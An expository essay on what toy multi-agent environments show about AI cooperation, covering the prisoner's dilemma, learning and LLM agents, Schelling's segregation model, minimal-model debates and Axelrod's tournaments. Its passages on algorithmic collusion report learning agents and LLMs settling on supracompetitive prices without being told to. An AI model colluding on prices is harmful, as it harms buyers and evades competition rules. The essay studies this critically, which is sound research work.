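# What toy multi-agent environments can and cannot show about AI cooperation

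## Games, learning agents and three kinds of claim

A toy multi-agent environment is a small artificial world in which two or more agents act, affect one another and receive payoffs under rules set by a researcher. Some are games with only two possible moves. Others are grids where simulated players gather apples, or markets with two sellers and an invented demand curve. Researchers use them to study whether artificial agents will cooperate, develop signals or collude. These environments are appealing because the researcher knows every rule, can change one at a time and can rerun the environment at will.

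Few people study a toy world for its own sake. Someone who reads that two pricing programs settled on high prices, for example, wants to know about prices in shops. Philosophers of science use the word "target" for the real system that a model is meant to tell us about, and most disputes over toy environments concern the inference from model to target. These inferences are becoming more ambitious. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) observe in *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* that the use of simulations with large language models (LLMs) is shifting from exploring what might happen to making claims about why it happens and when it will.

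### The prisoner's dilemma

One game recurs throughout this research. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, working at the RAND Corporation in early 1950, persuaded two colleagues to play it a hundred times in a row. Albert Tucker later supplied the story, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) retells. A prosecutor holds two accomplices in separate cells and invites each to confess. Whatever the other does, each is better off confessing, yet both fare worse if both confess than if both stay silent. Game theorists call silence "cooperating" and confession "defecting". With points in place of prison terms, a common version looks like this, your own points coming first in each cell:

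| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| You defect | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the other player cooperates, you earn 5 points by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If the other player defects, you earn 1 point by defecting and none by cooperating. Defecting earns you more either way, and you can see this from your own payoffs alone. Two players who reason like this get 1 point each, when they would have got 3 each if both had cooperated.

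A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no player can gain by changing their own choice alone. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, because either player could go from 3 points to 5 by defecting. If only one player cooperates, that isn't an equilibrium either, because the cooperator could go from 0 points to 1 by defecting. Mutual defection is the only equilibrium when the players meet once, because a player who switched to cooperating alone would drop from 1 point to 0.

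The exact numbers matter less than their order. Researchers usually also require that 3 exceed the average of 5 and 0, so that the players cannot do better by taking turns exploiting each other. The prisoner's dilemma is the best-known social dilemma, a situation in which each party gains by acting selfishly but all do better if all cooperate. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, distinguish two motives for defecting: greed (5 is more than 3) and fear (1 is more than 0). The prisoner's dilemma involves both, but some similar games involve only one, so a remedy that removes fear may do nothing in a game where greed is the only motive to defect.

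### What repetition changes

If both players know that the game will last exactly ten rounds, the argument for defecting still holds. In round ten there are no later rounds to affect, so both defect. Nothing they do in round nine can change that, so both defect in round nine too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Game theorists call this backward induction. It assumes that each player remains confident that the other is rational, even after moves that contradict this, and people do not play this way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people in long games of known length behave much as they do in games of unknown length, except in the last few rounds.

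Now make the end uncertain, so that after every round the game continues with probability δ. Let the other player follow a strategy known as GRIM: cooperate until the first defection, then defect for ever. If you always cooperate, you earn 3 points a round for an expected 1/(1 − δ) rounds. If you defect at once, you earn 5 points now and 1 point in every later round. Cooperating is at least as good when

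3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ),

which simplifies to δ ≥ 1/2. At δ = 0.8 the game lasts five rounds on average, and cooperating brings an expected 15 points against 9 for defecting. Two GRIM players are then in equilibrium, and they cooperate in every round.

Two players who always defect are in equilibrium too, because a lone cooperator would get 0 instead of 1. The folk theorem implies that, if future payoffs count for enough, any share of mutual cooperation from none to all can occur in some Nash equilibrium. Theory therefore does not determine the outcome of a repeated dilemma, but an experiment can show which of the many equilibria a given kind of player reaches. The most famous attempt to do this is Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments of the early 1980s, which a simple reciprocating program won twice.

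A headline can easily omit whether a game lasted one round or many. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested six language models in four social dilemmas. In single-round play, the newer models defected almost without exception. When the same models played repeatedly, with a continuation probability of 0.8, the average payoff rose from 0.07 to 0.59 on a scale where 0 is the payoff from universal defection and 1 the payoff from universal cooperation. "Language models defect" and "language models often cooperate" are both fair descriptions of that experiment, so neither claim is very informative without a description of the game.

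### Agents that learn and agents that arrive trained

A reinforcement learner starts with no strategy. It observes its situation, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. Its policy is the rule that picks an action in each situation, and it learns by adjusting that policy to raise the expected total reward (*Reinforcement Learning*, 2024). A discount factor usually makes later rewards count for less than immediate ones.

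In Q-learning, a classic method, the program keeps an estimate of how much reward will follow from each action in each situation. Suppose its estimate for defecting is 2 points, and it defects and receives 5. If later rewards count for nothing and the learning rate is one tenth, the estimate moves a tenth of the way towards 5, to 2.3. If later rewards do count, the program adds the best value it expects from the next situation to the reward before adjusting the estimate. It usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but it also makes some random moves, since otherwise it might never discover a better option. The agents that Leibo and colleagues trained acted entirely at random at first, and the share of random moves then fell to one in ten. "Cooperation" is the researcher's label for some of the resulting policies and does not appear in the learning procedure.

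In multi-agent work, researchers usually train several learners together. Leibo and colleagues used independent learners, meaning that each treats the other as part of the environment and does not reason about how the other learns. Each agent's environment therefore changes as its partner's policy changes, and what it learns depends on the partner it had. Two agents may work well together but badly with anyone else. Researchers can check for this by rematching them, that is, by pairing agents that were trained with different partners. Leibo and colleagues asked, "what social effects emerge when each agent uses a particular learning rule?" The answer may be different for another rule.

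An LLM agent is trained before the game begins, on a vast amount of text and usually also to follow instructions. The researcher writes a prompt that describes the role, the available moves, the payoffs and the play so far. The model replies with a move, and software adds that move to the record and sends the next prompt. The model's parameters usually stay fixed throughout the game, so any adaptation comes from the history in the prompt.

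The prompt in *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), for example, reflects several choices that someone else might have made differently. It describes the task as "a repeated two-option game for points across many rounds", names the moves Blue and Yellow to reduce the influence of the game's familiar wording, and lists payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0. It also describes the model as a human with limited ability to compute optimal strategies.

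Such choices can outweigh everything else. Ye and colleagues had pairs of identical models play ten rounds of the dilemma and described the same strategic persona to them in different formats. GPT-5.2 cooperated 98.2% of the time with a plain description and 23.0% of the time with a more descriptive one. DeepSeek's model changed much less, by at most 7.7 percentage points across persona formats. An LLM agent's cooperation rate therefore describes the model and the prompt together.

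The two kinds of agent also pose different problems for researchers. Tewolde and colleagues point out that researchers must build a reinforcement learner for a particular setting, which makes it hard to say what "the same" agent would be in a different one. A language model needs only a new description to play a different game. But a researcher who trains a learner from scratch knows what rewards shaped it. With a commercial language model, a cooperative move might reflect the incentives in the game, passages about the prisoner's dilemma in the training text, or later training to be agreeable, and researchers can't tell which from the move alone.

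### "Learning agents collude", read three ways

The sentence "learning agents collude" summarizes experiments in which reinforcement learners that set prices in a simulated market ended up charging more than competition would allow. "Collude" suggests a secret agreement, but *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) adopts a broader definition, under which learning algorithms collude when they produce supracompetitive outcomes that no human designed them to produce, with or without an agreement. A supracompetitive price is one above the level that sellers would settle on if they competed without coordinating. Even under this definition, the sentence can be used to make three quite different claims.

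Read as a possibility claim, it means that learning agents reach such prices under some conditions, however rarely. One sound example is enough to support it. The researcher has to show that the code matches its description, that prices exceed the competitive benchmark and that the agents were not instructed to collude. Data from real markets are unnecessary at this stage. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Agent-Based Modeling in the Philosophy of Science* (2023) notes that a model offered as a proof of concept needs no empirical validation, though its code always needs checking. Finding a bug or an incorrect benchmark would remove the claim's support, but a hundred simulated markets with low prices would not refute it. Fish and colleagues call the best-known Q-learning result a "proof of concept", which they mean both as praise and as a limit on what the result shows.

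The experiment shows that collusion is possible in the toy market. To conclude that it is possible in a real one, we also need reason to think that real sellers could meet the conditions that produced it. If the effect depends on a million undisturbed rounds of practice, collusion may be possible but commercially unimportant.

As a tendency claim, the sentence means that letting learning agents set prices pushes those prices up across a range of conditions, even if other forces sometimes outweigh the effect. To test this, the researcher must vary the learning rule, the number of sellers, the demand and the amount of noise. Understanding the mechanism also helps the researcher predict which changes should matter. These tests are worthwhile because existing results are mixed. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) reports from earlier work that whether prices end up competitive may depend on whether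 the algorithm learns from the payoffs of actions it did not take. It also notes that most of the research covers markets with two sellers, while theory and laboratory experiments indicate that collusion gets harder as the number of sellers grows.

A tendency claim is doubtful if the effect disappears or reverses after changes that should have left the mechanism intact. One competitive market does not refute it, since some other force may have kept prices down. But defenders can always appeal to an unnamed force, so the claim is testable only if they specify beforehand which factors could outweigh the effect.

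Running the same condition more times is no substitute for testing more conditions. Ye and colleagues ran each condition thirty times, which is enough to estimate a cooperation rate for one prompt, but a different prompt moved the rate by 75 points. More runs with the first prompt would have made the estimate more precise without revealing this difference. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) makes this argument more generally and proposes testing whether findings about cooperation hold under small changes in how the researcher presents the game, the agent and the history of play.

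The third reading is a prediction that prices in a named market will rise over a stated period once sellers adopt learning agents. Making that prediction requires facts about the market, including whether sellers use software that learns, which kind they use, how many rivals each has, how easily new ones can enter, and whether a regulator would step in. The best evidence compares prices before and after adoption with prices at similar sellers that did not adopt, as in the research on German petrol stations. If margins in the named market stay flat, the prediction is false, whatever the simulations showed. A good possibility result can still be a poor basis for prediction. Fish and colleagues list two barriers to real-world use of the older learning algorithms, which are that training is long and costly and that competitors can easily exploit a firm that adopts them.

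### Four targets for one result

A prediction specifies its target, but possibility and tendency claims often do not, so a reader may assume whichever target seems most alarming. Claims based on toy experiments on cooperation have at least four possible targets: human groups, today's markets, today's AI agents and future AI agents.

Q-learners can sustain high prices in a simulated duopoly. This result applies to today's markets to the extent that sellers use similar algorithms under similar conditions. It is weak evidence about human sellers, who can talk to each other and fear prosecution, unless someone shows that people learn prices in the same way. Today's LLM agents do not learn to set prices through millions of rounds of trial and error in the market, so testing them required a separate experiment, which Fish and colleagues ran. For future agents, the mechanism is the useful part of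 the result. If high prices persist because each seller expects a price cut to provoke retaliation, the same reasoning could apply to any capable agent that pursues long-term profit, whatever its design.

In experiments with language models, it is easy to confuse claims about people with claims about machines. Some researchers use the models as cheap substitutes for human subjects. Fish and colleagues contrast this with their own approach, which is to study AI agents in their own right as a new kind of economic agent. A model that defects where people would cooperate is a bad substitute for human subjects, but its defection is still a useful finding for anyone who plans to let that model negotiate.

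Even when the claim is about people, a result may answer one question and not another. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) placed language models in the networks of an earlier experiment in which people had played the dilemma with their neighbours. As the title indicates, the models cooperated as a group but did not faithfully imitate individuals. Such a simulation might be of some use to a planner who needs only the overall cooperation rate, but not to someone who wants to know how a person reacts to a neighbour's defection.

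Results about today's AI agents go out of date quickly. In the single-round games that Tewolde and colleagues ran, the older GPT-4o still cooperated about half the time in most of the dilemmas, whereas the newer models hardly ever did. Future agents can't be tested yet, but researchers can study the pressures that will select among them. Tewolde and colleagues simulated a population in which models with higher payoffs became more common, as if users kept switching to whichever did best. In single-round games, this selection drove out the more cooperative models. In repeated games, it raised the average payoff from 0.59 to 0.99, close to full cooperation. This is some evidence about later agents, assuming that users will choose them for their payoffs in interactions like these and that they will play roughly as the six models did. An agent with a new way of exploiting cooperators could change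 the result.

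## Schelling's checkerboard and the dispute over minimal models

Philosophers of science were arguing about what we can learn from toy worlds well before most experiments with learning agents. Their usual example is a model of residential segregation that the economist Thomas Schelling developed around 1970 and presented again in his 1978 book *Micromotives and Macrobehavior*. You can run it with a handful of coins on a board. It resembles no actual city, yet most commentators agree that we learned something about cities from it. They disagree about what we learned and how we could have learned it from such a simple model.

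### Fourteen coins on a small board

Schelling suspected that sharp segregation can arise among people who do not want it. In *Credible Worlds*, Sugden (2000) retells Schelling's example of the cafeteria at a baseball training camp. Players may be happy to sit at mixed tables but still feel awkward being the only one of their colour at a table of seven. If enough players avoid being outnumbered like that, the tables can become completely segregated.

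The model replaces players with dimes and pennies on an eight-by-eight grid, with some squares empty. A coin's neighbours are the coins on adjacent squares, including diagonals. Schelling calls a coin "content" if, for instance, at least a third of its neighbours are of its own kind. You find a coin that isn't content, move it to the nearest empty square where it would be, and repeat until every coin is content.

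A four-by-four board is enough to see what happens. D is a dime, P a penny and a dot an empty square.

```
Start        After two moves    End

D D D D      D D D D            D D D D
P P . P      P P . .            P P D D
D . D D      D P D D            . P . D
P P P P      P P P P            P P P P
```

We go through the starting board row by row from the top left. The dimes in the top row all have enough like neighbours. The first penny in the second row has only one penny among its four neighbours, so we move it diagonally down to the empty square in the third row, where four of its six neighbours are pennies. The next penny has only one penny among its six neighbours, but it stays because neither empty square would give it enough like neighbours. The penny at the right-hand end has four neighbours, all dimes. The nearest empty square would give it only two pennies among seven neighbours,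 so we move it to the far left of the row, where the first penny was. This gives the middle board.

The left-hand dime in the third row now has five neighbours, all pennies. You move it up to the third square of the second row, where five of its seven neighbours are dimes. The dime directly below that square has only two dimes among its seven neighbours, so you move it diagonally up to the last square of the second row, which leaves every coin content.

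Four moves turned alternating rows into one block of dimes and one of pennies. The share of touching pairs that were alike rose from 30% (8 of 27) to 69% (20 of 29), although no coin needed more than a third of its neighbors to be like it.

The coins' preferences could also be met without segregation. If dimes and pennies alternate like the squares of a chessboard, every coin is content: a coin in the middle has four like neighbours out of eight, one on the edge has two out of five, and one in the corner has one out of three. But moving one coin at a time tends not to produce this pattern. My choice of starting position would prove little by itself, but Sugden ran the model on a computer and confirmed Schelling's report of a very strong tendency towards segregation. He adds that the tendency appears at every strength of preference short of complete indifference. This cannot be true of every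 starting position, since no coin would move from the chessboard pattern.

### Credible worlds

Sugden asks what justifies drawing a conclusion about cities from Schelling's checkerboard. He reads Schelling as making three claims about the real world: that segregation occurs, that people commonly prefer not to be heavily outnumbered, and that this preference causes the segregation. Schelling offers informal evidence for both the preference and the segregation, and uses the coins on the board to support the causal claim.

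Schelling's model shows how the amount of segregation depends on the strength of the preference when everything else, such as the shape of the board, the number of groups and the rule for moving, is fixed as Schelling fixed it. The claim about cities is that segregation depends on the preference in much the same way under other conditions, including those of real cities. Writing all the assumptions into the claim would close this gap, but the resulting claim, that a city would become segregated if its people lived on a grid, came in exactly two colours, and so on, is a theorem and, as Sugden points out, tells us nothing about any actual city.

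So the step from model to world is an inductive inference, which can take several forms. Someone who observes both the preference and segregation in a real city may infer that the preference causes the segregation there too, which is an explanation. Someone who observes only the preference may predict segregation. Someone who observes only segregation may infer that the preference is at work, which philosophers call abduction. Abduction looks the riskiest, because laws or lenders that kept one group out of a district would produce much the same pattern. The explanation has the same problem, since a city can have both the preference and such laws.

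Varying the model is of limited help because, as Sugden observes, comparing models with one another cannot show that their results hold in the real world. He thinks credibility can bridge that gap. A credible model describes a world that could be real, so its assumptions have to fit together and fit what we know about real causes. Sugden compares it to a realistic novel, whose characters are invented but behave as such people would. He notes that we readily infer from segregation in Baltimore and Philadelphia that we will find it in Cleveland, and asks whether Cleveland's geography is any more like Baltimore's than like the checkerboard's.

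Inferring something about a real city from Schelling's checkerboard differs in an important way from inferring it from another city. Baltimore and Cleveland have similar banks, laws and histories, so they probably share causes of segregation that no researcher has thought of. An inference from one to the other can therefore succeed even if we misunderstand why cities segregate. An inference from the checkerboard can't, because the checkerboard contains only the causes that Schelling put there.

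### Overturning a belief about necessity

Grüne-Yanoff (2013), in *Appraising Models Nonrepresentationally*, thinks we can learn from the checkerboard without making this leap. On his account, we learn from a model when it justifies changing our confidence in a hypothesis about the world, which may be a hypothesis about what is possible or necessary. Before Schelling, he writes, many people believed that racist preferences were a necessary cause of segregation. In Grüne-Yanoff's version of the model, a coin moves if more than half of its neighbours are of the other kind. This rule represents a wish not to be in the minority, with no hostility to the other group, yet the coins still separate. Anyone who was confident in the old belief should therefore become less confident, and a policymaker who had planned to end segregation by fighting racism alone might reconsider.

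Philosophers call this kind of account a how-possibly explanation, meaning one that explains how something could come about rather than how it did. The term comes from William Dray, who used it in 1957 for accounts of events that people had considered impossible. Grüne-Yanoff shows that it now covers several projects. Some modellers start from actual conditions and look for any process that could lead from them to a known outcome. Others idealize everything, including the conditions and the outcome, to explore what a process can produce. Still others have an explanation that would be complete if they had evidence for it.

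Another of his examples is George Ainslie's 2001 model of self-control. Ainslie holds that people discount the future hyperbolically: the value they place on a reward is roughly inversely proportional to the delay. This makes a temptation overwhelming when it is close. Yet most addicts eventually overcome their addiction, and many researchers took such facts as evidence against hyperbolic discounting. In Ainslie's model, people also predict their future behaviour from their present choices, and these predictions in turn moderate the choices. He admits that this process can't be studied in controlled experiments. But if it operates, hyperbolic discounting is compatible with moderate self-control.

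Neither case requires the model to be accurate, and Grüne-Yanoff extends his defence to what he calls minimal models. In the strict sense that he and his critics discuss, these do not resemble the world, are not bound by natural laws and do not isolate any real factor. In *Why We Cannot Learn from Minimal Models*, Fumagalli (2016) objects that the defenders never say which properties of such a model are supposed to make it informative. He adds that perhaps no model is minimal in the strict sense, since almost any model resembles almost any target in some respect. If the definition is loosened to include models whose resemblance to a target nobody has yet established, he argues, it becomes trivial that we can learn from some of them. In his earlier paper, *No Learning from Minimal Models* (2015), he argues that we can learn nothing about a real target from a minimal model unless we add information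 or presuppositions about that target.

The checkerboard supports Fumagalli's view. The movement of coins gives us reason to doubt a belief about people only once we add that people can move house and that many dislike being heavily outnumbered. Grüne-Yanoff accepts much of this. He says that the preference is the one part of the model that Schelling tried to connect with actual behaviour, citing restaurants, clubs and classrooms, and that we learn from a model only in conjunction with background knowledge. They still disagree about whether a model that needs this added information counts as minimal, and how much of what we learn is due to the model itself. Fumagalli's demand is more useful to someone reading an experiment, because they can look for the added information and check it.

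### Two kinds of possibility

In 2022, Ylwa Sjölin Wirling and Grüne-Yanoff tried to dissolve the disagreement by separating two meanings of "possible". Something is epistemically possible for you if nothing you know rules it out. It is objectively possible if the world could be that way, whatever anyone knows. If historians discover that lenders and city ordinances segregated a certain city, it is no longer epistemically possible for them that mild preferences alone did it, but it may still be objectively possible for a city to become segregated through mild preferences. Something can also be epistemically possible but objectively impossible, since a person who knows very little can't rule out many things that could never occur.

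With this distinction in place, they argue, minimal models can justify claims of objective possibility about real targets, and those who disagree are either mistaken or talking about something else. Fumagalli rejects this in *Minimal Models, Minimal Results*, arguing that a minimal model cannot justify such a claim by itself. He allows that highly idealized models may do so, and recommends giving up the strictest definition of "minimal" in favour of more informative ones. Grüne-Yanoff's 2013 paper had been more cautious, holding that the most relevant possibility for these models was epistemic. That claim is easier to defend. The checkerboard shows that our knowledge does not rule out a certain cause of segregation. Determining whether a real housing market could work that way takes knowledge of housing markets.

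Sjölin Wirling, in *Is credibility a guide to possibility?*, doubts that a model's credibility can supply the missing support. Stories can be credible and still describe impossible things. In Philip K. Dick's *The Minority Report*, police arrest people for crimes that psychics have foreseen. The plot is coherent, although this kind of foresight may well be impossible. An early science-fiction story about a machine that disturbs the ether would have seemed credible to a reader who hadn't heard that physicists no longer believed in the ether. So someone's judgement that a model is credible is evidence of possibility only if that person has the right background knowledge. Defenders of credibility have not said what that knowledge is or how modellers acquire it.

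The laws of nature allow segregation without racism, but they don't tell us whether people in a housing market could produce it, and the social sciences have few laws that would settle the question. In *Extending Similarity-Based Epistemology of Modality with Models*, Sjölin Wirling proposes relying on similarity instead. We observe what actually happens in the model and infer that it could happen in a target that resembles the model in the relevant respects. This avoids the problem with fiction, but it also means giving up on learning from models that resemble nothing, which is close to what Fumagalli had asked for.

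Similarity is easier to establish for some software experiments than for the checkerboard. Schelling's coins stand for people, but a Q-learner in a simulated market is a real Q-learner. Running it shows directly what such a program can do in that setting, so nobody has to judge whether its behaviour is credible. The simulated market may not resemble a real one, however, and the added information is needed to show whether it does.

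### Caricatures that explain

Robert Batterman and Collin Rice use "minimal model" in a different sense, to mean a caricature that keeps only the essentials but may still resemble something real. McKenna (2021), in *Marc Lange on Minimal Model Explanations*, sets out and defends their 2014 account. Its main example is the lattice gas, a model of a fluid in which particles move between the points of a hexagonal grid according to a simple rule. No real fluid is built like this, but averaging over many particles reproduces the large-scale flow of real fluids. For example, the flow through a pipe is fastest in the middle and falls off towards the walls in a parabola. Batterman and Rice ask why anyone should trust such a caricature.

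They answer with a mathematical procedure called renormalization, which repeatedly replaces each small group of a system's components with an average. This removes details that make no difference at large scales. Within a space of possible systems, those that end up at the same fixed point, which further averaging leaves unchanged, form a universality class. Systems in the same class behave alike at large scales despite being physically different. Adding up dice rolls gives a rough idea of how this can happen. The total of many independent rolls follows a bell curve whether the die is fair or loaded, and only the average and spread of a single roll affect where the curve sits and how wide it is.

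For fluids, the features that survive are locality (particles affect only those near them), conservation and symmetry. The lattice gas shares these features, so its other differences from water are irrelevant to the flow. On this account, the caricature can explain the flow because someone has demonstrated that irrelevance, and resemblance alone would not be enough.

Lange (2015), in *On "Minimal Model Explanations"*, raises three objections. First, he asks why the model explains the water and not the other way round, if both belong to the same class. Scientists don't use a river to explain how a lattice gas behaves. Second, he argues that membership in the class is itself a feature the two systems share, whereas Batterman and Rice had denied that shared features explain the behaviour. Third, he sees no reason why an explanation that cites a symmetry must also explain why so many systems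 have that symmetry.

McKenna replies that Lange has mistaken what needs explaining. Batterman and Rice want to explain a pattern that many different systems share, so neither the model nor the water explains the other. Membership in the class is a common feature, but citing it is uninformative without the procedure that shows why the other details are irrelevant. The extra questions need answers for the same reason, since without them the match between the lattice gas and a real fluid might be a coincidence.

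This deals with the asymmetry, but it means the lattice gas by itself no longer explains anything. The explanation comes from demonstrating that the details it omits are irrelevant. A toy world therefore does not explain the real world just by producing similar output, however close the resemblance.

### What it would take for learning agents to form a class

Universality is not confined to fluids. Rice (2022), in *Modeling Multiscale Patterns*, applies the idea to flocking, using a model that Tamás Vicsek and colleagues published in 1995. Each particle moves at a constant speed and, at every step, turns to the average direction of the particles within a fixed radius, plus a random error. When the particles are dense and the errors small, they all end up moving the same way. When the errors are large, they move almost at random. Vicsek and colleagues measured the transition between the two.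 If η is the amount of noise and η_c the level at which order disappears, the average velocity just below that level grows roughly as

(η_c − η)^0.45.

Varying the particles' speed a hundredfold changed the model's behavior little, and later work indicated that what powers the motion does not matter either. The model might apply to bacteria, cells, fish, birds and people.

Modellers can also assume universality too soon. Holme (2021), in *Universality*, recalls that a team in Oslo tested a well-known model of avalanches in a sandpile. In the model, avalanche sizes follow a power law, so small avalanches are common, large ones are rare and no size is typical. Real sand did not behave this way, and the only uncooked rice that did was a particular type from one import shop in the Oslo suburbs. The shape and texture of the grains, or something else the model omitted, evidently mattered.

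To call learning agents a universality class, researchers would first need a pattern precise enough to measure, such as the rate at which cooperation rises with the probability of another round. They would have to show that differences in learning rule, network size and reward scale don't affect the pattern, preferably with an argument that also covers untested cases. They would also have to identify the features the pattern does depend on and show that it disappears without them. To apply the result to deployed agents, they would then have to check that those agents have these features.

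Existing results are not encouraging. The format of the persona prompt mattered greatly for one of the models that Ye and colleagues tested, and simulated prices may depend on which payoffs an algorithm learns from. Details like these would have to be irrelevant. A narrower group, such as one family of Q-learners in one type of game, might still qualify.

### Which belief did the result overturn?

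If a single experiment with learning agents hasn't been shown to belong to a class of systems that behave the same way, it is interesting only if it changes what people think is possible or necessary, as the checkerboard did. The test for each case that follows is therefore which belief about impossibility or necessity the result overturned, and whether anyone held that belief.

Even for Schelling's checkerboard, it is less clear than one would expect which belief the model disproved. Grüne-Yanoff reports a widespread belief that segregation requires racist preferences. Sugden notes that Schelling never specified which notions he had disproved, and suggests a different candidate, the belief that segregation requires either deliberate policy or strongly segregationist preferences. Someone who thought that housing policy alone could segregate a city would have accepted Sugden's version and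 rejected Grüne-Yanoff's. Still, a reasonable person could have held either belief, and the checkerboard counts against both.

If two learning programs come to cooperate in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, this doesn't newly show that self-interested players can sustain cooperation, because the folk theorem had already shown that. It might overturn a narrower belief, such as the belief that programs which treat each other as part of the environment can't learn to cooperate. The researchers should then be able to name someone who believed this, or a theory that implied it. If they can't, the experiment may still help support a tendency claim, but only together with results from other learning rules, games and partners.

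## Axelrod's prisoner's dilemma tournaments

Decades before anyone tried the prisoner's dilemma on language models, the political scientist Robert Axelrod held a tournament between computer programs to learn how people should play it. His *Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1980) presented the first results as a "primer" on playing well. *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984) applied the lessons to senators, trading nations and soldiers in the First World War. Other researchers have been rerunning the tournament and disputing those lessons ever since.

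### Two contests, one winner

Fourteen specialists from five disciplines, including economics and psychology, submitted programs to the first tournament. Each program played every other program, a copy of itself, and RANDOM, which cooperated at random half the time. Each game lasted 200 moves, with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Axelrod ranked the programs by their average points per game. Two programs that always cooperated would score 600 points each, and two that always defected would score 200 each.

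Tit for tat, submitted by the psychologist Anatol Rapoport, was the simplest program and won with 504 points. It cooperates on the first move and then copies the other player's previous move. Axelrod calls a program "nice" if it is never the first to defect, except possibly in the last few moves. The eight nice programs took the top eight places, and the best of the others scored only 401 points.

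The nice programs all scored about 600 points against each other, so their order depended on how they did against the rest, especially two low-scoring programs that Axelrod calls kingmakers. One of these, DOWNING, estimated how its opponent responded to its moves, but it initially assumed no response at all and so opened with two defections. Tit for tat and one other nice program scored about 600 points against DOWNING because their reactions led it to cooperate. The other six nice programs scored between 158 and 309 against it. *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer* (Rapoport, Seale and Colman, 2015) reprints the full table of scores.

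Tit for tat won Axelrod's first tournament, but tit for two tats, which defects only after the other player defects twice in a row, would have won if anyone had entered it. Axelrod had sent that program to prospective entrants as a sample.

*More Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Axelrod, 1980) reports on the second tournament. After reading about the first, 62 entrants from six countries wrote programs. They ranged from a ten-year-old hobbyist to physics professors, and this time they did not know how long the games would last. Rapoport submitted tit for tat again, and it won again.

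Tit for two tats would have come first against the earlier set of opponents, but when it was actually entered against a new set, it came only 24th. One reason was a program called TESTER, which defects on the first move and apologizes if the other player ever retaliates. Otherwise, it soon starts to defect on every other move. Tit for two tats never retaliates against this pattern, so it averages 1.5 points a move while TESTER averages 4.

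### Generations of programs, and some advice

Axelrod then simulated what would happen if people kept entering the successful programs and dropped the failures. Each program's share of the population grew or shrank in proportion to its score. A program with 2% of the population and a score 10% above the average would have 2.2% in the next generation. HARRINGTON, the only program in the top fifteen that was not nice, grew for about 200 generations by exploiting weak programs, then died out after they did. Tit for tat led throughout and was still growing fastest after a thousand generations. Axelrod also recalculated the tournament results with six very different mixes of opponents, and tit for tat came first in five of the six.

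Based on these results, Axelrod advised players not to defect first, to retaliate when the other player defects, to forgive afterwards, not to envy the other player's score, and to keep their strategy simple enough to understand. The advice about envy is the least obvious. Tit for tat can never outscore the player it is facing, because it defects only in reply, but it won by doing fairly well with almost everyone.

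### What a single mistake does

No program in these tournaments ever defected by accident. Suppose Ann and Ben both play tit for tat, and Ann defects by mistake in round 3.

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | C | C | D (slip) | C | D | C |
| Ben | C | C | C | D | C | D |
| Points (Ann, Ben) | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 5, 0 | 0, 5 | 5, 0 | 0, 5 |

In round 4 Ben punishes the slip, while Ann copies his last move and cooperates. In round 5 she punishes him for the punishment, and they keep alternating until one of them slips again. Each now averages 2.5 points a round instead of 3. The next slip is as likely to leave them both defecting as to restore cooperation. In a long enough game, however rare the slips, they spend half their time alternating, a quarter both cooperating and a quarter both defecting. That averages 2.25 points a round, the same as two players choosing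 at random, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes.

In the first tournament, JOSS played tit for tat but defected 10% of the time when tit for tat would have cooperated. Against tit for tat itself, JOSS's first such defection led the two programs to take turns defecting. Another, on move 25, left both defecting for the rest of the game. Axelrod gives the final score as 241 to 236.

One remedy is to forgive some defections. With these payoffs, Per Molander's 1985 formula gives a forgiveness rate of one in three. Another remedy is win-stay, lose-shift, which repeats its last move after earning 5 or 3 points and changes it after earning 1 or 0. If Ann and Ben both play this way, her slip leads to one round of mutual defection, after which both return to cooperating. Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund tested such strategies in 1993 in a simulation with errors and a steady supply of new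 strategies. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 90% of their runs reached steady cooperation, and in more than nine-tenths of those cooperative runs the population had settled on a strategy close to win-stay, lose-shift.

### Rerunning the tournament

The code for the first tournament is lost, but most of the code for the second survives. In *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) got the original Fortran programs working again and ran the contest 25,000 times, because some of the programs make random choices. Tit for tat won about 63% of the runs. A more elaborate variant by Otto Borufsen, which has ways of escaping cycles of retaliation, won 31%. Axelrod's result was therefore the most likely one, but Borufsen's program could easily have won instead.

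When Knight and colleagues added every possible combination of one to four newer strategies to the original field, tit for tat still won between 61% and 85% of the tournaments. But when they flipped 1% of moves at random, it dropped out of the top ten. When they entered all 272 strategies they had, the best of Axelrod's original entries was Borufsen's, in 16th place. Researchers had trained eleven of the top sixteen strategies by computer instead of designing them by hand.

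Knight and colleagues think the original field suited tit for tat unusually well. The second tournament's entrants knew that it had won the first, and many wrote programs that resembled it or cooperated well with it. Axelrod had expected this knowledge to make the second tournament a better guide than the first, but it also means that the second victory did not independently confirm the first.

Their revised advice contradicts some of Axelrod's. They recommend being a little envious, accept cleverness, and suggest matching the average level of cooperation around you. It also looks doubtful that mistakes generally call for more forgiveness, since the winner of their tournament with 1% errors cooperated slightly less than average. They admit that this test was unfair to the original entrants, who would have written different programs had they known about the errors. Like Axelrod's advice, theirs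 depends on which strategies compete. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people who add strategies to the collection presumably want to beat those already in it, and that adding a thousand near-copies of an unconditional cooperator would probably change the findings.

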